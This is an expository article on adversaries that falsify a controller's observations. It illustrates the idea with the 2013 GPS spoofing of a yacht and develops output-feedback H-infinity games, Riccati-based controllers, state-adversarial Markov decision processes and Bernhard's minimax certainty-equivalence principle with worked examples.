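# Adversaries that act on observations: output-feedback H-infinity games and state-adversarial Markov decision processes

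## What it means for an adversary to act on observations

An observation adversary falsifies the information a controller acts on but does not directly alter the controlled system. For example, it might corrupt an autopilot's position reading, so that the autopilot's own response causes the damage. Control theorists encountered this problem around 1990 in H-infinity control, which designs controllers for the worst possible disturbance. *H∞-optimal control and related minimax design problems* (Başar and Bernhard, 1991) formulates H-infinity control as a game. Attacks on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to act by trial and error, date from *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), by Huang, Papernot and colleagues. In that paper, input changes too small to interfere with human perception significantly reduced performance regardless of the task.

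In June 2013, for example, a team from the University of Texas at Austin, led by Todd Humphreys, boarded a 213-foot yacht bound from Monaco to Rhodes. UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013) describes the aim as coercing the yacht off its course without touching the steering wheel. According to the university's Cockrell School of Engineering, two graduate students on the upper deck broadcast a faint imitation of civil GPS signals towards the ship's two antennas until it overpowered the real signals. No alarm sounded, because the receivers could not tell the two apart. The team then made the reported position stray a little from the planned line. The crew corrected for this, and each correction took the ship itself off that line. The chart on the bridge showed a straight course even though the ship's wake curved. After several rounds the yacht was running parallel to its intended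 track, hundreds of metres away.

The crew did all the steering and steered sensibly given what they could see, and nobody had interfered with the engine, the rudder or the sea.

### The ship as a controlled system

A controlled dynamical system has a state, meaning the numbers that, together with whatever acts on the system from now on, determine how it will move. For a much simplified ship, let the state x be its distance in metres to the right of the planned track, with negative numbers for the left. Bernhard (2015), in *Linear Quadratic Zero-Sum Two-Person Differential Games*, writes the linear case as three equations:

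ẋ = Ax + Bu + Dw
y = Cx + Ew
z = Hx + Gu

Here ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, and the capital letters are matrices that describe the system. The crew chooses the control u and receives the measurement y, which here is the GPS position. The controlled output z contains the quantities the crew wants to keep small, such as distance from the track and steering effort. The disturbance w contains every input the crew does not choose. The matrix D determines how some parts of w, such as wind and current, affect the ship's motion, and E determines how other parts, such as counterfeit signals, affect the measurement. An adversary that can act only on observations cannot affect the motion through D.

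If the crew could read the state x directly, they could use state feedback, which computes u from x. Because they can read only y, they need output feedback, which computes u from the record of measurements. Wu's *Robust Control Lecture 4* solves the state-feedback problem first and then adds an observer, a device needed to reconstruct the state from the measurements.

False readings can do harm only if the controller needs readings. A crew who knew exactly where the ship started and how every current would act on it could switch off the GPS and steer by calculation, so a spoofer could not affect them. A spoofer can mislead the crew only when some other uncertainty, such as an unknown starting position or an unpredictable wind, makes the readings useful.

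### Zero-sum games, upper value and saddle point

*Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) defines a zero-sum game as a two-person game in which the players' payoffs always add up to zero. One number, the cost, therefore describes the outcome for both players. The controller tries to minimize it and the adversary tries to maximize it.

The result can depend on who commits first. Suppose the ship must pass a rock on the left or the right, and a rival stretches a net across one of the two passages. The cost is 1 if the ship runs into the net and 0 otherwise. If the captain must announce a side first, the rival puts the net there and the cost is 1. If the rival must place the net first, the captain takes the other side and the cost is 0. The upper value is the cost when the minimising player commits first and the opponent replies in the worst way, here 1. The lower value is the cost when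 the order is reversed, here 0. The upper value is never below the lower one, because replying is never worse than committing first.

If both players may toss a coin, the gap closes. A captain who picks a side at random has an expected cost of ½ wherever the net is, and a rival who places the net at random secures ½ whichever way the ship goes. When upper and lower value agree, their common number V is the value of the game, and a pair of strategies that attains it is a saddle point. In symbols, with φ for the controller's strategy, ψ for the adversary's and G for the cost that results,

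G(φ\*, ψ) ≤ V ≤ G(φ, ψ\*) for every φ and ψ.

At a saddle point, neither player gains by deviating alone. A designer must build the controller before facing an opponent, so the upper value measures what the design can guarantee.

Differential games, in which the state changes continuously under both players' controls, usually rest on the strong assumption that both players know the state exactly and instantly, though generally not the control their opponent is applying. Bernhard (2015), in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*, calls this complete information, which the yacht's crew did not have.

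### The H-infinity problem as a game

H-infinity control bounds the ratio of output energy to disturbance energy, where a signal's energy is the integral of its square over time. A controller achieves attenuation level γ if, for every disturbance w, the energy of the output z is at most γ² times the energy of w. If γ is small, even the most damaging disturbance of a given energy has little effect on the output.

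Finding the smallest possible γ directly is hard. The tractable question fixes a γ and asks whether some controller achieves it, and Bernhard gives the test as a game:

inf over φ, sup over w, of ∫ (‖z‖² − γ²‖w‖²) dt ≤ 0.

The terms inf and sup mean minimum and maximum, but they also cover limits that a player can approach and never reach. The opponent picks the disturbance, and its payoff is the output energy it causes minus γ² times the energy of the disturbance. If the payoff can never be positive, the bound on the ratio holds for every disturbance. If γ is 2, the controller passes the test only if a disturbance of energy 1 can never produce more than 4 units of output energy. A designer can then lower γ after each success and raise it after each failure until it is close enough to the smallest value that passes.

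With a linear controller and a ship that starts on its track, the highest value of the criterion the opponent can reach is either zero or infinite. Doubling w doubles z, which multiplies both terms by four, so if any disturbance makes the criterion positive, scaling that disturbance up makes the criterion arbitrarily large. This is why there is a critical level γ\* below which no controller keeps the criterion finite. For linear systems, two matrix equations called Riccati equations, together with a condition linking their solutions, determine whether a given γ is above or below γ\*.

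*On the Regret of H∞ Control* (2022) describes the upper value of this game as the soft-constrained version of the attenuation problem. "Soft" means that the opponent can choose any disturbance but incurs a penalty for it, instead of facing a fixed limit. The real sea has no intentions, but modeling it as an opponent ensures that the guarantee covers every disturbance, including malicious ones.

A one-move version of the ship example shows how falsified measurements affect such a game. Let the true offset be x and the reading be y = x + v, where v is the error. The crew shifts the ship sideways by u, to z = x + u. The opponent chooses both x and v and incurs a penalty of γ²(x² + v²). (Bernhard's finite-horizon criterion penalizes the unknown starting state in a similar way.) A crew that knew x would set u = −x and finish on track, achieving γ = 0. A crew that fully trusts the reading sets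 u = −y and ends at −v, so the opponent sets x = 0 and the ratio z²/(x² + v²) is 1. A crew that ignores the reading stays at x, so the opponent sets v = 0 and the ratio is again 1.

The best rule is to correct by half the reported offset. The ship then ends at (x − v)/2, and the opponent's most efficient choice is v = −x, which gives x² of output for 2x² of energy. So γ² = ½ and γ is about 0.71. No rule improves on this, because v = −x makes the reading zero whether the ship is 100 metres to the right or 100 metres to the left. The crew can respond to a zero reading in only one way, and any shift that helps in one case hurts by as much in the other. If the crew could see the state, γ would be 0, so the increase to 0.71 is due entirely to not seeing it.

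### Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning describes the same kind of situation in different terms, and its standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent chooses actions according to a policy π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state.

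The value function gives the total reward that an agent can expect when it starts in state s and follows π:

V_π(s) = E[ r₁ + βr₂ + β²r₃ + … ]

where E is the average over chance and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards in order of arrival. The discount factor β lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At β = 0.99, a hundred steps of delay shrink a reward to about 37 per cent of its face value. The value function also satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation: the value of a state is the expected next reward plus β times the value of the state that follows. Most algorithms in the field rest on it.

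In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network takes the state as input and outputs the policy, and training adjusts the network's parameters to increase the total reward (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). For the ship, the state might be its position and heading, the action a rudder angle, and the reward a small positive amount for each minute spent near the planned track.

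H-infinity control uses γ for the attenuation level, while reinforcement-learning papers use it for the discount factor. From here on, γ always means the attenuation level and β the discount factor. The other terms correspond as follows.

| Control theory | Reinforcement learning | On the yacht |
|---|---|---|
| state x | state s | true position |
| measurement y | observation | GPS position on the chart |
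| control u | action a | rudder order |
| controller φ | policy π | the crew's way of steering |
| disturbance w | adversary's perturbation | counterfeit signal |
| cost, to minimise | reward, to maximise | staying near the track |

Because the reinforcement-learning agent maximises, the minimum and maximum also swap places, and the agent can guarantee a maximum over policies of a minimum over adversaries.

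### Three places to attack

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test tasks for reinforcement learning under disturbance, sorts disruptions by where they enter the loop between agent and environment. A change to the environment alters the transition probabilities, as when somebody loads the yacht with ballast and it turns more slowly than it did in training. A change to the action occurs between decision and execution, as when the bridge orders ten degrees of rudder and a tampered steering gear delivers five. A change to the observation replaces the true state s with a false one before the agent acts. The paper also allows for falsified rewards, which matter mainly while an agent is still learning.

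Tampered steering gear looks much like odd hydrodynamics to the agent. Both make the ship respond to a rudder order in an unexpected way, which amounts to a change in p(s′ | s, a), and in both cases the crew sees where the ship has actually gone. If a current pushes the ship 100 metres to the right, the next position reading shows this and the crew steers left. If an adversary falsifies the position reading, the crew loses the information it needs to correct the course.

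A method that protects against one kind of attack may not protect against another. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 algorithms across 273 perturbation settings and found that the kind of shift a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well. The three places are therefore useful for classifying attacks but a poor guide to choosing a training method.

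### One action for every state it might be

An observation adversary knows the true state, but the agent does not. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) describes one step of the game. The adversary looks at the true state s and selects an observation from an allowed set B(s), usually states close to s. The agent receives that observation and acts on it. The environment then transitions from the true state s, even if the agent observed a different one. This is the state-adversarial MDP that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020. Its set B(s) strictly limits what the adversary can do, whereas H-infinity control penalizes larger disturbances. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a car that plans its route from a wrong GPS position and may drive into a wall.

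Suppose the yacht is approaching a harbour mouth and is either 100 metres too far left or 100 metres too far right. It must turn one way or the other, and the wrong turn wrecks it. With the state known, the problem is trivial: turn right in the first case and left in the second. If the spoofer may shift the reported position by up to 100 metres, both cases can produce the same reading, dead centre. The crew's rule attaches one response to that reading, and the response has to serve for both positions. Write c(s, a) for the cost of action a in state s, 1 for a wreck and 0 for safety. Then

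max over s of min over a of c(s, a) = 0, while min over a of max over s of c(s, a) = 1.

Here too, the difference is between replying and committing, but the crew must now commit without knowing the position of their own ship. Tossing a coin reduces the chance of a wreck to ½ in either position, which is one reason randomised policies matter more under false observations than in an ordinary MDP. Memory can also help. A ship cannot jump, so earlier readings may rule out some of the positions that fit the current reading, and Kaplowitz and colleagues argue that an agent that uses those earlier readings can do better than any agent without memory.

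The standard model for decisions with hidden states is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP, too, the agent receives an observation in place of the state. Each observation has a fixed probability in each state, and the agent uses these probabilities to update its belief, a probability for each state it might be in, as observations arrive.

Suppose the yacht is on track with probability 0.9 and 100 metres off with probability 0.1, and an honest receiver identifies the right case 95 per cent of the time. After the reading "on track", Bayes' rule raises the probability of being on track to about 0.994. If a spoofer controls the receiver and sends "on track" in every case, the same reading carries no information and the probability stays at 0.9. The crew cannot do the calculation until they know who is choosing the reading and by what rule. Kaplowitz and colleagues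 raise this objection, noting that the observation probabilities are fixed in a POMDP, whereas here they depend on the adversary's policy.

If the spoofer's rule were fixed and the crew knew it, the problem would turn back into a POMDP, which the crew could solve. But the worst spoofer chooses a rule to exploit the way the crew steers. If the crew learned to ignore "on track" and trust every other reading, the spoofer would soon send false readings of other kinds.

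## The linear H-infinity controller when disturbances enter the measurements

Control theory has fully solved one version of the spoofing problem, in which the plant (the controlled system) is linear and the opponent is penalized for the energy of every disturbance. *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis, 1989) derives the two Riccati equations and the linking condition mentioned in the previous section, and gives a formula for a controller that works whenever these conditions hold. Methods from a 1984 workshop could already solve the problem, but they needed several Riccati equations of increasing size and tended to produce controllers with far more states than the plant. The 1989 controller has exactly as many states as the plant. Wu's lecture calls this the "DGKF" solution, after the authors' initials.

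### The plant and its false readings

dx/dt = Ax + B1w + B2u
z = C1x + D12u
y = C2x + D21w

These are the equations of the previous section in the notation that most control papers use. B1 replaces D, B2 replaces B, and D21 replaces E.

The term D21w is the part of the reading that does not come from the state, such as receiver noise or the offset a counterfeit signal adds to the reported position. Wind and current enter through B1w.

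Doyle and colleagues impose some scaling conditions to keep the formulas short. The condition D21D21ᵀ = I means that one unit of disturbance moves a reading by one unit, and that no measurement channel is free of error. If one unit of disturbance moves a reading by μ metres, the designer divides the reading by μ to meet the condition. The condition B1D21ᵀ = 0 keeps the disturbances that act on the plant separate from those that distort its readings. Matching conditions on D12 make ‖z‖² equal to ‖C1x‖² + ‖u‖², so control effort always adds to the output. The control must also be able to stabilize any unstable part of the plant, and the readings must reveal that part.

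### The control Riccati equation

Suppose first that the controller can see the state. The matrix X solves the control Riccati equation

AᵀX + XA + C1ᵀC1 − XB2B2ᵀX + γ⁻²XB1B1ᵀX = 0.

The number xᵀXx is the most the opponent can gain from state x if the controller plays optimally. The first two terms describe how the plant's own motion changes this number, and C1ᵀC1 adds the penalty for being off target. The B2 term is how much the control reduces the number. The B1 term is what the opponent gains by pushing the plant, minus the γ² penalty on the disturbance's energy. Lowering γ reduces this penalty, so X grows.

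Helmersson, in *Robust Multivariable Control*, derives the equation by completing the square. Whenever X solves it,

‖z‖² − γ²‖w‖² + d(xᵀXx)/dt = ‖u + B2ᵀXx‖² − γ²‖w − γ⁻²B1ᵀXx‖².

If the plant starts and ends at rest, the derivative integrates to zero, and the criterion of the H-infinity game equals the integral of the right-hand side. A controller that measures x can set u = −B2ᵀXx, which makes the first square zero and leaves a term that is never positive. The opponent's best reply is w = γ⁻²B1ᵀXx, which makes the second square zero.

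A controller that measures only y cannot remove the first square. If it uses an estimate x̂ and sets u = −B2ᵀXx̂, the square becomes ‖B2ᵀX(x − x̂)‖², so estimation errors matter only if they change the control. The designer must keep the energy of the resulting control error below γ² times the energy of r = w − γ⁻²B1ᵀXx, the opponent's departure from its best strategy. Output feedback is therefore an estimation problem in which the disturbance is the worst-case one plus r.

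### The estimation Riccati equation and the coupling condition

The matrix Y solves the estimation equation, which mirrors the control equation:

AY + YAᵀ + B1B1ᵀ − YC2ᵀC2Y + γ⁻²YC1ᵀC1Y = 0.

Y measures uncertainty about the state. Disturbances to the plant increase it through B1B1ᵀ, and measurements reduce it through the term with C2. The last term increases Y in the directions of the state that contribute to the output z, so the estimator corrects errors in those directions more strongly.

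If B1 is zero and the plant is stable on its own, Y = 0 solves the equation and the estimator ignores the readings, like the crew that can switch off its GPS.

Doyle and colleagues prove that a controller with attenuation below γ exists if and only if both equations have stabilising solutions X ≥ 0 and Y ≥ 0, and

ρ(XY) < γ².

Here ρ is the spectral radius, the largest absolute value among a matrix's eigenvalues. The first two requirements can hold for a γ that no output-feedback controller achieves. X measures the penalty for an offset and Y measures how large an undetected offset can be, and their combined effect can be too large even when each is acceptable alone. The inequality involving ρ also guarantees that a unique worst-case state exists in Bernhard's minimax certainty-equivalence principle, the subject of the next section.

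The condition ρ(XY) < γ² can also be derived algebraically. The estimation problem left after the control step has its own Riccati equation, whose coefficients contain X. Stan (2009), in *H∞ optimal control*, works with this equation and remarks on its dependence on X, which has no counterpart in classical theory. The equation's solution is Y(I − γ⁻²XY)⁻¹, which is valid and non-negative exactly when ρ(XY) < γ².

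### The central controller

When the conditions hold, one controller that achieves the bound is

dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + B2u + B1ŵ + ZYC2ᵀ(y − C2x̂)
u = −B2ᵀXx̂
ŵ = γ⁻²B1ᵀXx̂
Z = (I − γ⁻²YX)⁻¹

The controller runs a model of the plant alongside the real one. The terms Ax̂ + B2u move the estimate as the plant would move. The gain ZYC2ᵀ determines how far the estimate moves to reduce y − C2x̂, the difference between the actual reading and the predicted one. The control is the full-information law applied to the estimate.

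An ordinary observer has no equivalent of the term B1ŵ, which moves the estimate as if the disturbance were following its worst-case strategy. The controller can only approximate this strategy because the strategy depends on the true state. The matrix Z adjusts the gain to account for the same worst-case disturbance, and Z grows without limit as ρ(XY) approaches γ².

Infinitely many other controllers achieve the same bound. Doyle and colleagues describe all the controllers that achieve it with one formula, whose free parameter Q can be any stable system with worst-case gain below γ. Setting Q = 0 gives the central controller. *Robust output-feedback stabilization for incompressible flows using low-dimensional H∞-controllers* (2021) uses the same pair of Riccati equations to stabilise fluid flows. The controller has as many states as the plant, which matters a good deal in that application.

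The opponent in this theory may know the true state. *H2/H∞ Control for Stochastic Differential Systems with Partial Observation* (2026) treats a related problem in which both the control and the worst disturbance are functions of the observations. Its worst disturbance has a similar form, −γ⁻²B1ᵀ times a linear function of the state estimate rather than the true state.

### How this differs from LQG control

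Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, a standard method since the 1960s, treats w as random noise of known strength and minimises the average of ‖z‖². It combines a state-feedback law with a Kalman filter, which computes the best running estimate of the state from noisy readings. Its two Riccati equations are those above without the γ⁻² terms. As γ tends to infinity, Z approaches the identity, ŵ vanishes, and the central controller becomes the LQG controller.

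Without those terms, the two halves of the design are independent. The LQG control law does not depend on B1, which describes how disturbances enter the plant, and the Kalman filter does not depend on C1, which defines what the designer wants to keep small. For example, if two yachts have identical hulls and receivers, but one must hold its track and the other its heading, their Kalman filters are identical. Their H-infinity estimators generally differ because, as Doyle and colleagues stress, H-infinity estimation depends on the output being estimated.

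LQG also always has a solution under the basic conditions on the plant, whereas the H-infinity equations have none when γ is too small. But LQG has no guaranteed robustness to model errors. Lecture slides from Louisiana State University give a two-state plant for which a suitable choice of weights makes the closed loop unstable under an arbitrarily small error in the controller's gain.

The same slides compare the two designs on a pair of masses joined by a spring and a damper, with a disturbing force and noisy position readings. When the design had to protect both positions, the worst-case gain from disturbance to output was 6.09 for the LQG controller and 4.36 for the H-infinity controller. When it had to protect only the second mass, the figures were 0.5202 and 0.5189. The H-infinity controller's worst-case advantage can therefore be large or negligible, and one has to calculate it to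 know which.

### A scalar example in full

The following is an original calculation from the formulas above. A boat's offset x from its track changes with the current w1 and the rudder u. The reading is wrong by μw2, and the crew wants to keep both offset and rudder small:

dx/dt = w1 + u, y = x + μw2, z = (x, u).

A large μ describes a sensor that is cheap to falsify. Dividing the reading by μ gives y/μ = x/μ + w2, which meets the scaling condition with C2 = 1/μ. The other coefficients are A = 0, B1B1ᵀ = 1, B2 = 1 and C1ᵀC1 = 1. The Riccati equations become

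1 − X²(1 − 1/γ²) = 0, so X = γ/√(γ² − 1)
1 − Y²(1/μ² − 1/γ²) = 0, so Y = μγ/√(γ² − μ²).

X exists only if γ > 1, and Y only if γ > μ. The coupling condition XY < γ² reads μ < √((γ² − 1)(γ² − μ²)). Squaring both sides gives

μ² < γ⁴ − (1 + μ²)γ² + μ²,

and therefore γ² > 1 + μ².

The best guarantee is 1 with perfect measurements and √(1 + μ²) with measurement errors. The second value is 1.005 at μ = 0.1, 1.414 at μ = 1 and 2.236 at μ = 2. For the plant dx/dt = ax + w1 + u with μ = 1, the LSU slides give a best guarantee of √(a² + 2) + a. At a = 0 this is √2, which matches the first formula at μ = 1.

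Each threshold corresponds to something the opponent can do. The limit γ > 1 comes from a steady current, because the boat stops drifting only if the rudder cancels the current, so the output energy is at least the energy of the current. The limit γ > μ comes from hiding the drift. The opponent lets the boat drift very slowly to an offset x and sets w2 = −x/μ, so that the reading stays at zero and the crew has no reason to steer. Each second then adds x² of output energy for about x²/μ² of disturbance energy, a ratio of μ². An opponent who can do both does better than one who can do only one of them.

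At μ = 1 and γ = 1.2, both Riccati equations have a positive solution, X = Y = 1.81, but XY = 3.27 exceeds γ² = 1.44, so the formula for Z gives −0.79 and the filter gain is negative. A reading to the right of the estimate would move the estimate to the left, and the closed loop is unstable.

For this boat the central controller simplifies to u = −Xx̂ with

dx̂/dt = −x̂/X + (ZY/μ²)(y − x̂).

The table gives the design for several values of γ at μ = 1. The last column is the average of x² + u² when both disturbances are white noise of unit strength, the case where LQG is optimal.

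| Design | Control gain X | Filter gain ZY/μ² | Worst-case gain | Average cost in noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQG (γ → ∞) | 1 | 1 | 2.41 | 2.00 |
| γ = 2 | 1.15 | 1.73 | below 2 | 2.38 |
| γ = 1.5 | 1.34 | 6.71 | below 1.5 | 7.12 |
| limit γ = √2 | 1.41 | unbounded | 1.41 | unbounded |

The worst disturbance for the LQG controller is constant. Suppose the current pushes the boat to the right at rate 1 and the opponent adds −0.414 to the reading. The boat settles 2.414 to the right of the track, but the reading is 2, and at that reading the controller applies exactly enough rudder to cancel the current. The false reading makes the boat look closer to the track than it is, and it takes only about 0.17 units of energy for every unit used on the push.

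Tightening the guarantee from 2.41 to 2 raises the average cost by about a fifth, while tightening it further to 1.5 more than triples the cost. The jump comes from the filter gain, because a fast filter leaves the opponent little time to hide an offset but also passes ordinary receiver noise straight to the rudder.

### How each condition fails

As γ falls, X and Y grow, and so does ρ(XY). Doyle and colleagues distinguish two ways in which the control equation can stop having an acceptable solution, and the same two apply to the estimation equation. In the first, the equation no longer has a stabilising solution, and no controller, even an unstable one, achieves a norm below that γ. In the second, X grows to infinity, and below that γ a solution exists again but is no longer non-negative.

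The second failure is easy to miss, as the LSU plant with a = 1 shows. At γ = 0.9 its formula gives X ≈ −8, and the control law is u ≈ 8x. The closed loop is then dx/dt ≈ 9x + w1, so any offset grows exponentially. Yet the frequency response from w1 to z peaks at about 0.896, which is below the bound of 0.9. The requirement X ≥ 0 excludes such cases.

If X goes to infinity at some γ, the product XY normally exceeds γ² before γ reaches that value. Doyle and colleagues conclude that the coupling condition is the most likely of the three to fail first, as it does in the boat example.

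The a = 1 plant is unstable, so accurate readings matter more for it than for the boat. A controller that sees the state can get arbitrarily close to γ = 1. With corrupted readings, the best level is √3 + 1, about 2.73, compared with 1.41 for the boat.

### Why the design is a search over γ

A designer has to try one γ after another because the three conditions only test whether a given γ is achievable, and in general no formula gives the smallest one. Finding the worst-case gain of a fixed system also takes a search, whereas the LQG average can be computed in a finite number of steps. Frazzoli (2011), in *H∞ Synthesis*, searches by bisection, starting from a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound equal to the worst-case gain of the LQG controller, and halving the interval with each test. For the boat with μ = 1, the upper bound is 2.414. The test fails at 1.207, succeeds at 1.811 and 1.509,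 fails at 1.358, succeeds at 1.433 and fails at 1.396. The smallest achievable γ is therefore between 1.396 and 1.433, and its true value is 1.414.

Designers usually stop a little short of the optimum. In one LSU example, a tight search reached γ = 0.7849 with a controller whose fastest pole lay above 32 million radians per second, so it responds to input changes within a fraction of a microsecond. A looser search stopped at γ = 0.7875, a third of a per cent worse, with the corresponding pole near 2,300 radians per second.

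At the optimum, the boat's controller no longer filters its measurements. The filter gain becomes infinite, x̂ equals y, and the control is u = −√(1 + 1/μ²)·y, a fixed multiple of the latest reading. Its worst-case gain is √(1 + μ²) at every frequency, and Frazzoli says that optimal H-infinity designs in general have the same gain at every frequency. Trentelman and Willems (2000), in *Dissipative differential systems and the state space H∞ control problem*, require only that the gain be at most γ, whereas Doyle and colleagues require it to be strictly below γ. They again find two Riccati equations and a coupling condition, but the number of states in the controller now depends on the solutions.

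### What the guarantee covers

The bound on output energy holds for every disturbance of finite energy, provided that the closed loop starts at rest. Because it holds for each signal separately, it applies whether the opponent knows the controller, sees the true state or picks w at random. A spoofer who transmits forever uses infinite energy, but the bound still holds over every finite interval from the start because the controller cannot react to the future.

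The bound limits a ratio, so if the opponent makes the false readings a hundred times larger, the guarantee allows the boat to be a hundred times further off its track. The bound also applies to total energy, and gives little information about the largest offset at any one moment. *New Dualities in Linear Systems and Optimal Output Control under Bounded Disturbances* (2023) considers the same kind of plant with disturbances of bounded size and minimises a different norm, again using two Riccati equations.

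These conditions apply only to the plant as modelled. They don't guarantee the controller's performance on the real ship if the design hasn't allowed for a rudder response slower than the matrices specify, or for a second ship in the channel. Designers can allow for model errors by treating them as disturbances. Wu's lecture embeds the H-infinity synthesis in D-K iteration, which alternates between designing the controller and rescaling the signals that represent model error.

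## Bernhard's minimax certainty-equivalence principle

The central controller of the linear theory uses a single estimate x̂ as if it were the true state. The algebraic derivation gives a formula for x̂, with the extra term B1ŵ and the matrix Z, but no interpretation of it. Around 1990, the French control theorist Pierre Bernhard interpreted x̂ as the state that would be worst for the controller among all the states consistent with its record. This interpretation also applies to nonlinear plants, and the second Riccati equation and the coupling condition both follow from it.

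The principle takes its name from stochastic control, where the LQG controller applies the state-feedback law to the Kalman filter's estimate as if that estimate were the true state. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to general nonlinear stochastic systems, where it is no longer optimal, and bounds the loss when costs and dynamics are smooth. Bernhard's principle also applies the state-feedback law to an estimate of the state, but it uses a different estimate.

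### The problem and the procedure

Let the plant and its measurement be

dx/dt = f(x, u, w), y = h(x, w),

and let the cost over a voyage of length T be

J = N(x₀) + ∫ L(x, u, w) dt + M(x(T)).

The opponent chooses the starting state x₀ and the disturbance w. The controller chooses a rule that computes the present control from past controls and measurements, with the aim of minimizing the largest possible J. In the H-infinity game, L is ‖z‖² − γ²‖w‖² and N is a penalty for starting far from the expected state.

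Searching directly for the best rule is generally infeasible because the rule takes as input the whole record, which keeps growing. Bernhard's procedure needs one function computed in advance and one maximisation at each instant.

1. Solve the full-information game, in which the controller sees the state. This gives V(t, x), the worst remaining cost from state x at time t, and the feedback φ(t, x) that achieves it.
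2. At time t, consider every starting state and disturbance history that would have produced exactly the record so far. For each possible present state x, let W(t, x) be the largest past cost, N(x₀) plus the integral of L up to t, over those histories that end at x. This is the cost-to-come. If no history ends at x, set W(t, x) = −∞.
3. Find the state x̂ that maximises V(t, x) + W(t, x).
4. If there is only one such state, apply u = φ(t, x̂).

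Suppose the yacht's chart has shown it on track for an hour and the crew have kept the rudder still. The yacht could still be 50 metres to the right if a current pushed it there and a spoofer hid the drift. Many combinations of current and false signal could have done this, and W(t, 50) is the past cost under the one best for the opponent. An offset of 500 metres would have taken far more disturbance, so its W is much lower.

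V + W is therefore the worst total cost of the whole voyage if the yacht is at x now, since W covers the opponent's possible past actions and V its possible future ones. The worst-case state is often not the state that maximizes W, because a state that was slightly harder for the opponent to reach may be much more damaging from now on.

Step 2 takes the most computation because W is a function on the whole state space, which in general no finite list of numbers can describe. Didinsky's thesis, *Design of minimax controllers for nonlinear systems using cost-to-come methods*, identifies this as the main practical obstacle. It finds the method most useful for two classes of problems, one of which is problems that satisfy certainty equivalence.

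### The theorem and why it holds

Suppose V is a continuously differentiable solution of Isaacs' equation, the differential equation for the full-information game:

−∂V/∂t = min over u of max over w of [∂V/∂x · f(x, u, w) + L(x, u, w)], V(T, x) = M(x).

Suppose also that, for every time and every record that can arise, V + W attains its maximum at exactly one state. Then u = φ(t, x̂) minimises the worst-case cost over all rules that use only past controls and measurements. The cost it guarantees is

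max over x₀ of [V(0, x₀) + N(x₀)].

This is the same cost that a controller that sees the state could guarantee if the opponent chose the starting state. When the hypotheses hold, not seeing the state therefore doesn't raise the guaranteed cost. The disadvantage of not seeing it is that the hypotheses may fail. In the one-move ship example, both crews can guarantee a cost of 0 as long as γ² is at least ½, but below that level only the crew that sees the state can guarantee a finite cost.

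The short half of the proof shows that no rule based on measurements can guarantee a cost below the full-information cost, because a controller with full information could use the same rule.

For the other half, define G(t) as the maximum of V(t, x) + W(t, x) over x. G is the worst total cost still compatible with the record, if the controller were to see the state from now on. The aim is to show that G never rises. W evolves forward in time according to

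∂W/∂t = max over w with h(x, w) = y of [L(x, u, w) − ∂W/∂x · f(x, u, w)].

At the peak x̂ the slopes of V and W cancel, so ∂W/∂x = −∂V/∂x there. Adding ∂V/∂t gives the rate of change of G:

dG/dt = ∂V/∂t + max over w with h(x̂, w) = y of [∂V/∂x · f(x̂, u, w) + L(x̂, u, w)].

If the controller applies u = φ(t, x̂), the maximum over all w equals −∂V/∂t by Isaacs' equation. Here the maximum covers only disturbances that fit the measurement, so it is at most −∂V/∂t, and dG/dt ≤ 0 for every possible measurement. At time T, V equals M, so G(T) is the largest J among all histories that fit the complete record. The true history is one of these, so the actual cost is at most G(T), which is at most G(0), the cost in the theorem.

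The formula for dG/dt requires the maximizing state to be unique. G is the maximum of a family of curves, one for each state, and by Danskin's theorem its slope equals the slope of the top curve only if a single curve is on top. If two states tie, G rises at the faster of their two rates. The control φ(t, x₁) stops the total from rising for x₁ but may let it rise for x₂. In the harbour example, turning right saves the yacht in one of its two possible positions and wrecks it in the other.

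The sketch assumes that W is smooth, but a proof can avoid this assumption by maximising over disturbance histories directly. An upper value V of the full-information game is enough, so the game need not have a saddle point. The worst disturbance need not be unique either; Didinsky, Başar and Bernhard (1993), in *Structural properties of minimax policies for a class of differential games*, require only a unique worst-case state trajectory.

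Another way to prove the theorem is to treat W itself as the state of a new game, a state the controller observes perfectly. Matthew James's lecture slide *Certainty Equivalence* gives the key fact that, when the maximiser is unique, max over x of [V + W] solves the new game's dynamic programming equation. Bernhard took this approach in *Sketch of a theory of nonlinear partial information Min-Max control* (1993). It gave him a condition for certainty equivalence that was weaker than the one already known in continuous time, but stronger in discrete time.

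The hypotheses are hard to verify for a nonlinear plant, since they concern every possible record. A reviewer of *Structural properties of minimax controllers for a class of differential games*, which assumes a smooth V and unique maximisers, remarked that the article contains no examples satisfying these assumptions. Helton and James (1998), in *On verifying the certainty equivalence assumptions in nonlinear ℋ control*, distinguish two ways the principle fails, one where V + W has no maximum and one where it has more than one maximiser.

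### How the worst-case state moves

Didinsky, Başar and Bernhard also found that certainty-equivalent controllers have the structure of a Kalman filter, with a gain that depends on the filter's own state. The calculation is short when the measurement is y = h(x) + v and the opponent pays γ²‖v‖² for the error v. Differentiating the condition that the slope of V + W is zero at x̂ gives

dx̂/dt = f(x̂, φ(t, x̂), ŵ) + 2γ² H⁻¹ (∂h/∂x)ᵀ (y − h(x̂)).

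Here ŵ is the worst disturbance to the plant at x̂, and H is the curvature of V + W at its peak, negated to make it positive. The first term moves the estimate as the plant would move under ŵ, which is why B1ŵ appears in the linear controller. The second term corrects the estimate towards the reading.

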